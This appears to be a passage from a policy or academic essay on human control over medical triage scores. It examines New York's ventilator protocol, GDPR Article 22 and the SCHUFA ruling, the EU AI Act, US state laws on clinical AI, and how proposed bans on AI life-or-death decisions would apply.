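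The 2021 software also shows how little people may understand of the instructions they give. Severe symptoms scored 3 points, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. For each trait the participant wanted to prioritise, the software added 0.25 for patients who had it and subtracted 0.25 for those who did not. A score of 2.5 meant intensive care. If a participant ticked the boxes for patients under 60 and for parents, a 45-year-old mother with average symptoms would score 2.5, and so would a childless 70-year-old with severe symptoms. If one bed was left, the pre-set software would give it to whichever of them came first. The participant would have decided, probably without realising it, that being under 60 and a parent can make up for a whole grade of illness, and would have had no say in the tie-breaker.

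These experiments are weak evidence about New York's protocol, because a state committee spent far longer on its rule than participants spent on a few questions about age, sex, family and occupation. But the experiments suggest that people who only set the values beforehand feel little responsibility for what follows, and feeling responsible is part of what tracing requires.

### The officer, the doctor and the committee

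Four of Boyd's 10 points come from an old kidney condition and the timing of one drug, and without those points he would be in the red category. A system under meaningful human control should include someone who can take this into account and is accountable for the result.

The triage officer has the authority to assign a colour but sees only the data. Tracking fails because the officer does not know the reasons that would favour Boyd and probably could not act on them. The officer might partly satisfy tracing by understanding the chart and its weaknesses and accepting responsibility for applying it correctly. But if Boyd's family asked why an old kidney condition should count against him, the officer could only say that the chart counts it.

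Boyd's doctor knows the reasons and could explain them, but cannot give him the machine or win an appeal when his total is correct. The doctor still has to face the family. Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* described a similar position. They expected to answer for errors involving software they had not designed and did not control, while patients insisted that "there has to be a physician behind it". Under New York's rules, the doctor would talk to the family about the decision but would not make it.

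The committee has the best claim to control. The protocol reflects the committee's reasons for saving the most lives, ignoring long-term survival and putting children first. The committee considered these choices at length, and the state published its arguments. Kozlovski distinguishes being answerable for a decision, or in a position to explain it, from being accountable, or open to blame for it. The committee is answerable for nearly everything in the protocol that applies to all patients. It seems less accountable, because it offered hospitals voluntary guidance for a different disease and never chose between Ames and Boyd.

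Tracing also requires somebody to understand what the system can do. The Task Force wrote its rule for influenza, and researchers learned only later how poorly SOFA could rank Covid-19 patients on life support. In the spring of 2020, nobody from the committee to the officer could have known how well the score would work for these patients. An official who activated the protocol then could still have taken responsibility for doing so, but only by recognising that it was a gamble.

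Under the 2018 account, a committee member alone might satisfy tracing, since it requires only one person anywhere in the chain of design and operation. In their 2026 paper, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in medicine a physician must have control too, because lawmakers cannot take on the particular responsibilities between a doctor and a patient. New York's protocol fails on this stricter view. The physician responsible for Boyd has no control over his place in the queue, and the physician who does have some control has no relationship with him.

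### Is it enough to write the rule?

Someone could reply that the committee's control is enough and that bedside control would make things worse. The committee had time to hear arguments and no patient of its own to favour. Its rule treats similar people alike, as the match run does. Van der Waa and colleagues also accept that a system can be under meaningful control when machines take every action, if the results match people's values and guidelines and people feel in control because they gave the instructions.

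Evidence from elsewhere in medicine supports part of this reply. The triage teams in Washington State often disagreed, and transplant staff who diverted kidneys from the match run gave them disproportionately to people who had waited less time. Giving the teams and staff more discretion would have made either system respond better to relevant reasons only if they had good reasons and acted on them.

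People who write a rule can respond only to reasons they have thought of. New York's Task Force recognised this when it let the treating doctor exclude patients for unlisted conditions as deadly as the listed ones. It apparently did not let the doctor act on unlisted facts in an adult patient's favour. The doctor can therefore use their own judgment to remove Boyd from the queue but not to move him up.

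The committee's defender can propose a better rule, but it would fix only the problems that people have noticed. The committee could tell staff to compare patients with their usual results, as Tennessee's plan allows for disabled patients. This would fix the case of Boyd's kidneys, and a hospital should prefer it to leaving each officer to spot the problem. But it would not help a man whose illness keeps his total unchanged while staff cure his appendicitis, and an exception for him would not help the next unexpected patient. Somebody must also decide whether each exception applies, so a rule with enough exceptions brings back the judgment it was meant to replace.

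Some unforeseen reasons to depart from a triage rule, such as SOFA's racial miscalibration or the slow recovery of Covid-19 patients, can't be seen at the bedside. In the spring of 2020, an officer following New York's schedule of time trials would have had little sign that the trials were too short. Within weeks, people with many patients' records would have had to find the problem and people with authority over the rule to correct it. Han and Koch advised against keeping to the schedule only after the surge in New York had passed.

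Control over a triage rule must therefore continue after the committee has written it. Somebody must watch the results and be able to change the rule during the emergency. Somebody who knows the patient must also be able to take a reason that the rule omits to a person who can act on it. How much this second requirement adds depends on what the rule is for. It adds less to the kidney formula, which mostly compares claims that a computer can record accurately, such as years of waiting. The surgeon can also still decline an organ that is wrong for Dunn. New York's protocol uses a score as a stand-in for each person's chance of survival, so a fact about one patient can show that the stand-in is wrong.

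Such a reason could count without the treating doctor making the choice. The doctor could state the reason in writing, and an officer treating neither patient could accept or reject it and record why. Reviewers could then see which departures had a good reason and which patients those departures favoured, which the transplant network's codes often do not show. An understaffed hospital may not have time for this, and doctors would be tempted to find a reason for every patient. New York accepted a similar risk when it relied on treating doctors' judgment for children.

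## When the law counts a score as a decision

Laws define automated decisions in different ways. Some definitions depend on how much a score affects the person. Others depend on how much a human did before the result took effect, what the software is for, or what part it plays in the final choice.

Few of these legislators were thinking of ventilators, so suppose the hospital treating Ames and Boyd has put New York's chart into its record system. The software adds up the SOFA points and shows a colour. The triage officer sees both and signs the order. No court appears to have applied any of these laws to such a system, so their wording is the main guide to how they would apply.

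### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. The obvious argument against applying it is that a human makes the final decision, and SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on that argument in a case that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in 2023.

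A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked the agency what it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. The woman went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

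The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has invoked the right not to be subject to such decisions.

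Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the harder step was to call the score itself a decision, since nobody disputed that refusing credit is a decision or that software had produced the score. The court took that step by looking at what lenders did with the score. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another, depending on how each bank uses it.

### A SOFA band under Article 22

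If Ames and Boyd's hospital were in Frankfurt, Article 22 would apply if there was a decision, it rested solely on automated processing, and its effect was serious enough. Boyd may die without the ventilator, so the effect is serious enough. The officer also draws on the colour at least as strongly as the bank drew on the credit score, since the chart gives an instruction for each colour and the officer has few other facts to go on. In a hospital where doctors see the totals but weigh them with everything else, somebody would have to check how often the patient with the lower total got the ventilator to find out how strongly the doctors drew on the totals.

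The processing is automated because software adds up the points. Doctors supplied some of the inputs, such as Boyd's mild confusion, but SCHUFA's credit scoring counted as automated even though people supply the records of unpaid debts behind a score. The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health.

Article 22 probably would not apply if medical students worked out the totals by hand, as they did at one American hospital that prepared to ration ventilators. But the patients would be in the same order, and the officer would have no more control than if a computer had calculated the totals.

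The hospital could also argue that the gap arose because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies. A hospital that calculates the score and acts on it can explain both steps, so a court might not need to call the score a decision. The court could instead ask whether the officer played a real part in setting the order of patients. The result would probably be the same, because an officer who reads off a colour adds very little.

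If Article 22 applies, the hospital needs an exception. The regulation allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and a substantial public interest laid down in a proportionate law. The GDPR's usual permission to use health data for medical care is not enough.

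Consent would not work for Ames and Boyd. Boyd, who is struggling to breathe, has no reason to agree to a ranking that puts him behind Ames, and the hospital could not rank them if only Ames agreed. The remaining option is a law. Voluntary guidelines like New York's would not be enough, and Germany has had no triage statute since its constitutional court struck one down in 2025.

A new statute could authorise the software, but it would have to include the minimum protections the CJEU listed. Patients must be able to get a human to intervene, to give their own point of view, and to challenge the decision. New York's immediate appeals would fall short, because they cover only errors in applying the rules. Article 22 sets no time limit for the human to intervene, and an intervention after the staff had connected Ames would be of little use to Boyd.

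Patients can also demand an explanation. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. A hospital using SOFA could give Boyd's family the points table, but one using a vendor's trained model might, like the bank, have a score and no explanation of how it was produced.

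Article 22 may change. Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to move away from reading it as a prohibition. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on wider changes to data protection law. Talks between the EU institutions were to follow, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing article remained in force.

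### How much a human has to do

A hospital can stay outside Article 22 if a human is genuinely involved, because the decision is then not solely automated. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that this involvement must be meaningful. A reviewer who approves every score without thinking does not take the decision outside the article. The guidelines call for a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The triage officer has only the data on the chart, and it is unclear whether the officer may move Boyd up a colour.

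The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The more the outcome depends on the score, the harder it is to call the human involvement meaningful. The government can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement do or do not count, so a minister could decide, without waiting for a court, whether a triage officer's involvement counts.

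British law is looser than the EU's for most decisions. A lender may automate a refusal if it tells the applicant, lets them comment and contest the result, and involves a person on request. But under the Act, a solely automated decision that uses health data still needs either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. The hospital would therefore face much the same obstacles in London as in Frankfurt.

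The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, taking into account the input data and additional factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

This is a better test than counting overrides, because a careful doctor who nearly always agrees with the ranking can produce notes on each patient. The officer in Ames and Boyd's hospital could show only that the points had been added correctly. The officer would also have trouble with the "additional factors", because the screen never shows the important one for Boyd, that his creatinine has been 2.6 for years.

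### High risk, whoever makes the choice

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by purpose, so whether a score is a decision hardly matters. The Act puts the riskiest permitted uses in a high-risk class. Annex III, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists such uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in point 5(d). The Act also prohibits some practices outright, but triage isn't one of them.

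Software like the tool that suggests an urgency level to American emergency nurses would clearly belong in the high-risk class, even though a nurse may choose another level. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only do a narrow clerical task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A tool that evaluates each patient's health does this, so its maker could not avoid the high-risk rules by calling the score advisory.

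It is less certain that the entry covers software for choosing between Ames and Boyd. The entry appears beside systems that classify emergency calls and dispatch ambulances, so a manufacturer might argue that it does not extend beyond the emergency department. In that case, point 5(a) might apply instead. It covers AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential services, including health care. The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site, gives the example of software that sends invitations to breast screening. The software is high-risk if it also evaluates who is eligible, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care. Software that ranks Boyd behind Ames resembles the eligibility check, while an early-warning score that prompts a doctor to see Boyd resembles software that only identifies people who need care.

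However, the Act applies only to AI. Its definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Ames and Boyd's hospital has programmed a points table and a chart, so its software is probably not AI under the Act. A trained model that only gave doctors an estimate of each patient's chances would count as AI, so the Act would regulate it even though it is less binding than the hospital's software.

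If the hospital did use a trained model, Article 14 would govern how people supervised it. The article requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to VDE, a German engineering association, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and guard against automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

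A strictly binding score would be hard to reconcile with that list. The hospital would have to let somebody disregard the output in Boyd's case, and nobody there can if the officer must follow the colour. But Article 14 doesn't specify what the overseer must know about the patient. An officer who had full power to reject the model's ranking, but no information beyond it, might satisfy the wording. The hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this doesn't necessarily mean they must have seen Boyd.

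The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. For many of them, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The annulled German triage law also required two people to agree, but the AI Act has no such rule for triage.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one had been published, on how companies manage quality.

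### The part a score plays

Under American federal law, the role of decision software matters mainly in determining whether it is a medical device. Since 2016, software has been exempt if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance to be more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Urgency still counts against an exemption, because a clinician who has to act at once may have no time for that review.

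Software that adds up SOFA points for a doctor who is weighing many other facts could well be exempt, since the doctor can check each point against the table. The case for exemption would be weaker if the maker sold the same software to triage officers who were supposed to act on the colour within minutes. If the software counted as a device, the hospital could still use it, but the maker would have to meet the agency's requirements. The agency doesn't review a hospital's rule about who gets the last ventilator.

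Some states have gone further with health insurers, after disputes like the suit over UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care. Since January 2026, Nebraska has barred the use of an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such a denial personally, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas has had a broader rule since September 2025, which bars reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

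Suppose a program predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home. The insurer's doctor reads the prediction and the medical chart, and refuses to pay for an eighteenth day. This is lawful in Nebraska because the doctor also based the refusal on the chart. The Texas definition includes systems that suggest or recommend a conclusion, so the refusal is probably unlawful there, even if the insurer argues that the doctor made the determination and the program only informed it.

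If the doctor never opened the chart, the refusal would break the Nebraska rule too, but the patient would have to prove it, which is hard because a signature looks the same whether or not the doctor read anything. The Texas rule is easier to enforce because the insurer's own computer logs would record that the program had contributed. But it also stops an insurer from using an accurate prediction to help a conscientious doctor decide against useless care.

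These laws cover denials of insurance coverage, so none applies to a hospital choosing between two patients. If a state extended them to triage, their effect would depend heavily on the wording. Under "sole basis", an officer who had only the colour would be in breach, but a hospital could probably comply by giving the officer one more fact to consider. Under "wholly or partly", even the German doctors who examined Ames and Boyd and then glanced at a computer's totals might be in breach.

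California's definition of an automated decision system is broad in a different way. *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a health care software bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the definition already in state law. It covers any computation that uses machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that helps or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. A score that only assists a doctor can therefore qualify. The definition excludes several ordinary tools, including databases and calculators.

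The SOFA software is hard to classify because its score materially affects Boyd, but a nurse with a pocket calculator could produce the same score. The original points table also came from a consensus meeting of specialists, not from statistical modelling. SOFA-2 is more closely tied to data because its developers also analysed patient records. A court could decide that the new version is an automated decision system and the old one is a calculator, although both add up six numbers and the officer uses the totals in the same way.

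### Utah's draft on meaningful review

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that defines human review in more practical detail. The draft is proposed for the 2027 legislative session and has no bill number, and the office describes it as "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises it.

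The draft divides clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider has reviewed the action. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review by a clinician. Review is meaningful if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review.

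| Practice that does not count as meaningful review | Does the triage officer do this? |
|---|---|
| Checking only a sample of the outputs | No. The officer signs an order for every patient |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | No, but New York's later review of all cases would not count |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | Yes, if the officer just makes sure that all six organs have points |
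| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | No. Nothing happens until the officer signs |
| Reviewing with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | Yes. The officer lacks the information to tell whether Boyd's total is misleading |

Even with plenty of time, the officer wouldn't have enough information to pass. The officer probably lacks the authority too, because New York's chart seems to leave no room for rejecting a correctly calculated colour. A doctor who had examined both patients could pass, but only with a manageable number of patients. The triage teams in Washington State's simulations spent under two minutes on a typical patient, and the draft sets no minimum time.

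The failure affects which class the software belongs to. The officer makes an affirmative decision by signing, so the hospital could call the system assistive. But if the officer's review isn't meaningful, the system seems closer to the autonomous class, at least if deciding who gets a ventilator counts as treating. The locked cabinet that opens for the patient with the lower total would be easier to classify, because it opens before any clinician has reviewed the result. This all assumes that the software is AI, and a programmed points table might not be.

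Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one that lets the company Doctronic test AI that renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these agreements adjust how an existing rule applies to a specific product for a limited, supervised period. The draft would not allow the agreements to waive malpractice liability.

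It would also change who is liable for mistakes. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. That would help an officer who saw only a plausible total of 10, but not the hospital that chose and configured the software. For systems that act before review, anyone who controls the system could be sued for malpractice as if they were a health care provider, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one controller. A hospital that had set the cut-offs might count as a controller.

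Reviewers also need to know how a tool works. The federal health department has finalised its plan to drop the disclosure rule for predictive tools in certified record systems, effective 28 December 2026. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain the information themselves before they use a tool.

Hospitals also could not require staff to use a tool as a condition of employment. The officer could refuse the software, add up Boyd's points on paper and get the same 10. Boyd would remain yellow, because the hospital's allocation rule would still bind the officer.

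### Bills to protect overrides

Two other proposals would protect clinicians who depart from a score. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee, and there is no sign of later action.

The U.S. Senate bill's definition of decision software includes tools based on clinical practice guidelines as well as trained models, so it would probably cover the hospital's programmed chart, which the EU's AI Act probably would not. Employers would need a policy ensuring that outputs do not replace a health professional's independent judgment. Professionals could override an output, meaning make a decision contrary to it, if they judged this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. An employer that punished them for it could face a lawsuit, with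 damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation on top of any lost pay. The bill also covers staff who decide on insurance coverage, so it would apply to the kind of target that UnitedHealth allegedly set.

This works well when the software concerns one patient's care, but not when two patients need the same machine. Boyd's doctor could judge a ventilator appropriate for Boyd and override the colour, while Ames's doctor could just as honestly insist on following it. The bill has no rule for choosing between them. A hospital might reply that only the triage officer is acting on the output, but the officer has never met Boyd and has little basis for judging what is appropriate for him.

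The bill would also bar employers from sharing data that identify which professional overrode the software, except to explain a decision to a patient or in legal proceedings. This would stop managers from circulating league tables that shame doctors into following the software. It could also make it harder for outside reviewers to notice that one officer's overrides nearly always favoured the same kind of patient, a pattern that the transplant network's records suggest can occur. The hospital could still review how the software performed.

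The April version of California's AB 2575 would similarly have forbidden employers to use technology to replace or limit a worker's professional judgment in patient care. Hospitals, doctors' associations and insurers objected that the bill would burden "well-established clinical scoring tools" as well as newer AI. Technology groups argued that software for reading X-rays had usefully replaced part of radiologists' judgment for years. The bill's author agreed to drop the ban, along with a duty to inform patients. By 21 April 2026, when the privacy committee considered these changes, the bill had passed two other Assembly committees but was not yet law.

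The amended bill would still require hospitals to tell staff about a tool's inputs, its known biases and how its makers tested it, normally 90 days before its first use. It would forbid employers to punish a worker solely for overriding an output or relying on one. A hospital sued over harmful software could not argue that a clinician's failure to override the software relieved it of responsibility, though it could present evidence that the clinician was partly at fault.

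But the bill protects only workers "providing direct patient care" from punishment. Boyd's doctor qualifies but has no power to change Boyd's colour. The triage officer may have some power to change it but does not treat Boyd, so the bill probably would not protect the officer.

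## What a ban on AI life-or-death decisions would forbid

The bills that protect overrides are meant to shield clinicians who disagree with the software, on the assumption that it will go on ranking patients. Other people simply demand that AI not decide who lives and who dies. Most of them are thinking of weapons, or of chatbots that replace doctors. Whether their demand would change anything for Ames and Boyd depends on how legislators wrote it into law.

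### Who asks for limits

The broadest appeal is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which dates from a January meeting in New Orleans. Its more than 900 signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. It calls for humans to have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems", but doesn't mention triage or life-or-death decisions. It also says humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", so a committee could let software decide who gets a ventilator without violating the declaration, as long as somebody could override the result. In a poll on the declaration's website, 80% of 1,004 likely voters preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. These options are too broad to show what voters would think of a ventilator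 score.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons use language closer to "life-or-death decisions". The European Left, an alliance of left-wing parties, insists that AI must not decide who lives and who dies. European Left's *AI* (2026) responded to the announcement in September of an American military command for autonomous warfare. The alliance wants a ban on autonomous weapons that can kill or harm people without meaningful human control. Pope Leo XIV declared in an encyclical that it was "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. PBS reported the remark alongside his criticism of remote warfare, but refusing somebody the last ventilator is also irreversible and often lethal.

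Governments have agreed, in a non-binding international text on AI ethics, that people should not as a rule hand life-and-death decisions over to AI, and that a human should make the final determination. The text doesn't define a life-and-death decision, and a hospital could argue that the triage officer's signature is the final human determination.

Medical groups mostly want to stop AI from replacing doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution for a section of the American Medical Association (AMA), proposed model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against licensing AI "providers". Existing AMA policy, reprinted with the resolution, favours a human in the loop for most medical decisions. That human must be a licensed physician who could do the same work without AI and can override its output. New York's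 triage officer might meet the training requirement but probably not the override requirement.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, lists triage among the situations where AI can be especially harmful in its petition *Regulate AI in Healthcare*, and objects to letting AI systems "decide who does or doesn't get care". But the group asks for rules and caution rather than a ban, and leaves room for AI to help with diagnosis. Maine does have a ban, though a narrower one. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the state bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions or to interact independently with patients. A therapist can tell fairly easily whether the law applies, because it names the profession and the tasks.

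### A bill that would license autonomous triage

The most detailed text on machine triage is a model bill that would allow it, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), written for state legislatures by the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas. The bill would let a state license a company to provide care through AI. The highest grade of licence covers "fully autonomous AI", which may diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without a human supervising each case, including for critical conditions.

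The Cicero Institute's summary of *The AI Clinical Services Act* presents the bill as an alternative to bans and heavy restrictions in states such as California and Illinois. The institute argues that AI will spread through health care whatever legislators do, so the choice is between regulated and unregulated use. It adds that shortages of doctors already harm patients.

A company would normally start with a two-year provisional licence. To get a full licence, it would have to show that its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. New rules that materially restricted AI providers would need the votes of two thirds of an advisory board and evidence of a risk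 to patients.

Earlier versions of the model bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). ALEC, a conservative policy network, has since posted the text as a draft for its members to debate (*Clinical AI Services Act*). The wording on advice has loosened. The Iowa bill expected a clinician to "review, contextualize, and determine" what to do about each suggestion for each patient, while the August model bill expects the clinician only to determine how to proceed.

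The bill counts "inappropriate triage" as an adverse event that a company must report. It also defines a critical condition, roughly one that will probably cause death or serious permanent harm without prompt treatment. This is the closest any of these texts comes to defining "life-or-death", and it was written by people who want to license AI for such cases.

The bill seems to be written for one patient at a time. A licensed autonomous or supervised system "must act solely in the best clinical interest of the patient", and a system that chooses whether Ames or Boyd gets a ventilator cannot do that for both. An autonomous provider must also get Boyd to acknowledge that he may seek care from a human at any time, but that is little help to him when there is no other ventilator. Read strictly, the bill would license software to tell someone with chest pain to go to hospital, but might forbid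 it to ration ventilators. A regulator could avoid this by treating fair rationing as part of good care, though New York took the decision away from treating doctors because it thought the duty to ration fairly conflicted with the duty to care for their own patients.

### What the words leave open

A legislator who wanted to ban AI life-or-death decisions would have to settle what each part of the phrase means.

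*AI* could mean only models trained on data, or any software that produces a score. The Cicero Institute's bill would license "clinical AI services" without defining AI, so it might cover a hospital's programmed SOFA chart. The EU's AI Act probably does not cover such a chart. A still wider definition would include any fixed procedure, even one on paper.

*Life-or-death* is easy to apply to a ventilator, because Boyd may die within hours of the choice. It is harder to apply to a kidney, because dialysis can keep Ellis alive for years and he is unlikely to die because of any single match run, yet people die every day on transplant waiting lists. Insurance decisions fit the term even less well, though American campaigners have called the approval of treatment a life-and-death choice too. A definition that covers everything that changes somebody's chance of dying would include ambulance routes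 and clinic closing times, while one limited to immediate death would leave out most of the scores hospitals use. The term also has to cover choices that save people, such as a machine's decision to restart a heart.

*Deciding* is the hardest word to apply. A human chose New York's cut-offs and a human signs each order, but software can do everything in between. The same argument has come up over insurers. The Minnesota House of Representatives (2026) reported on a bill to prohibit the use of AI to review requests for advance approval of treatment. A representative of the state's nonprofit insurers replied that a licensed provider already makes each refusal, as state law requires. Both sides could be right if the provider signs refusals that software has in effect already chosen.

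### Four possible bans

These choices lead to at least four different laws:

- A *model ban* would forbid using a trained model to help make a life-or-death choice.
- A *review ban* would forbid any score or automatic rule from taking effect in a life-or-death case until a human had reviewed the result.
- A *reliance ban* would forbid any score or automatic rule from settling a life-or-death outcome in practice, whoever signed the order.
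- A *values ban* would forbid machines from choosing what to aim for, or how much one person's claim should count against another's.

One of the two new test cases is an implanted defibrillator, a small device in the chest that monitors the heartbeat and gives an electric shock if the rhythm becomes deadly. A cardiologist sets the limits for treatment, such as a rhythm above 200 beats a minute that lasts for a certain number of beats.

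The other is battlefield triage. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced In the Moment, a program to study when people would hand difficult decisions to algorithms, with medical triage as the main example. It chose situations in which experts disagree, so there are no agreed right answers. Researchers instead measure traits of human decision-makers and try to give an algorithm the same traits. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios around six such traits. One was moral desert, which includes whether a casualty's own conduct caused the injury. They then prompted language models to decide as a person high or low in each trait would. DARPA has also run the Triage Challenge, in which teams use drones, robots and sensors to spot casualties who need help first. Those systems supply measurements for medics to weigh,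 so the table uses an algorithm of the first type, which picks the casualty.

The table treats a choice as life-or-death if someone may die because of it, even much later, and accepts a signature as review.

| | Model ban | Review ban | Reliance ban | Values ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA protocol on paper | Allowed | Allowed: the officer signs | Forbidden | Allowed |
| SOFA protocol, calculated automatically | Allowed | Allowed: the officer signs | Forbidden | Allowed |
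| Trained deterioration model | Forbidden | Allowed for alerts; unclear for patients with no alert | Allowed, unless staff check only flagged patients | Allowed |
| Organ match run | Allowed, unless fitted formulas count as trained | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Implanted defibrillator | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Battlefield triage algorithm | Forbidden | Allowed if a medic confirms each choice | Forbidden if medics nearly always follow it | Unclear |

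### Why the results look wrong

The model ban would not change any ventilator protocol in this table, or any that American states published for the pandemic, because they are all points tables written by committees. Ames would still get the ventilator and Boyd would still be yellow. But the ban would remove the deterioration model, which is used only to send a doctor to the bedside, not to refuse care. A hospital that wanted to ration ventilators with a model that predicts better than SOFA would have to use SOFA instead.

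The ban's effect on transplants would depend on whether its definition of AI included formulas fitted to data. The kidney formula is a points table, but statisticians created the index that sorts donated kidneys into bands by fitting an equation to the survival of past transplants. The lung score also uses fitted estimates of survival. A trained model gets its weights in much the same way, with more data and a more complicated equation. If the definition included all fitted formulas, the ban would stop much of the national transplant system. If it didn't, a vendor could avoid the ban by replacing a neural network with a simpler equation.

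A ban on decisions without human review would stop the match run, however the legislator defined AI. The surgeon who accepts a kidney for Dunn reviews that offer, but nobody reviews Dunn's place ahead of Ellis. Under the ban, someone would have to approve each list before staff made any offers. That person could only rubber-stamp the order or rearrange it, and rearranging it could bring back the problems of out-of-sequence allocation.

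The same ban would forbid defibrillators that deliver shocks without human approval. Without resuscitation, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10% with each minute of delay, so a device that waited for approval would often act too late. The shock is a machine's life-or-death decision, although few people would call it that. The patient agreed to the device beforehand, it acts only for that patient, and nobody else loses anything when it fires. A legislator could exempt devices that meet these conditions, but Boyd's case would meet none of them.

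The review ban would allow New York's protocol because the officer signs. It would forbid the protocol if the legislator adopted the test in Utah's draft, which requires the reviewer to have enough information and authority to reject the result. That small change in the definition of review would affect Boyd more than the choice between a review ban and a model ban.

Only the reliance ban would cover Boyd without such a change, and it would do so by forbidding reliance on a sheet of paper, which is hard to describe as a limit on AI. The ban would also be difficult to enforce, because a doctor's agreement with a score does not show whether the score determined the decision.

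The values ban permits nearly everything in use, including the locked cabinet that opens for the patient with the lower SOFA total, because a committee chose the rule. It would stop a language model from deciding how to weigh drinking against having dependants when allocating a kidney. The battlefield algorithm is a harder case because its values come from people, but nobody chose them as a rule for others. If a model imitates a medic who gives extra weight to blameless casualties, that preference could spread, without any committee's approval, to every unit that uses the software. The planned kidney formula raises a milder version of this problem because its weights are optimized.

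### The arguments for a ban

Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights group, separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough. It reserves bans, which it calls red lines, for harms of the second kind. The distinction is useful here because most objections to machine triage concern harms that a safeguard could at least reduce.

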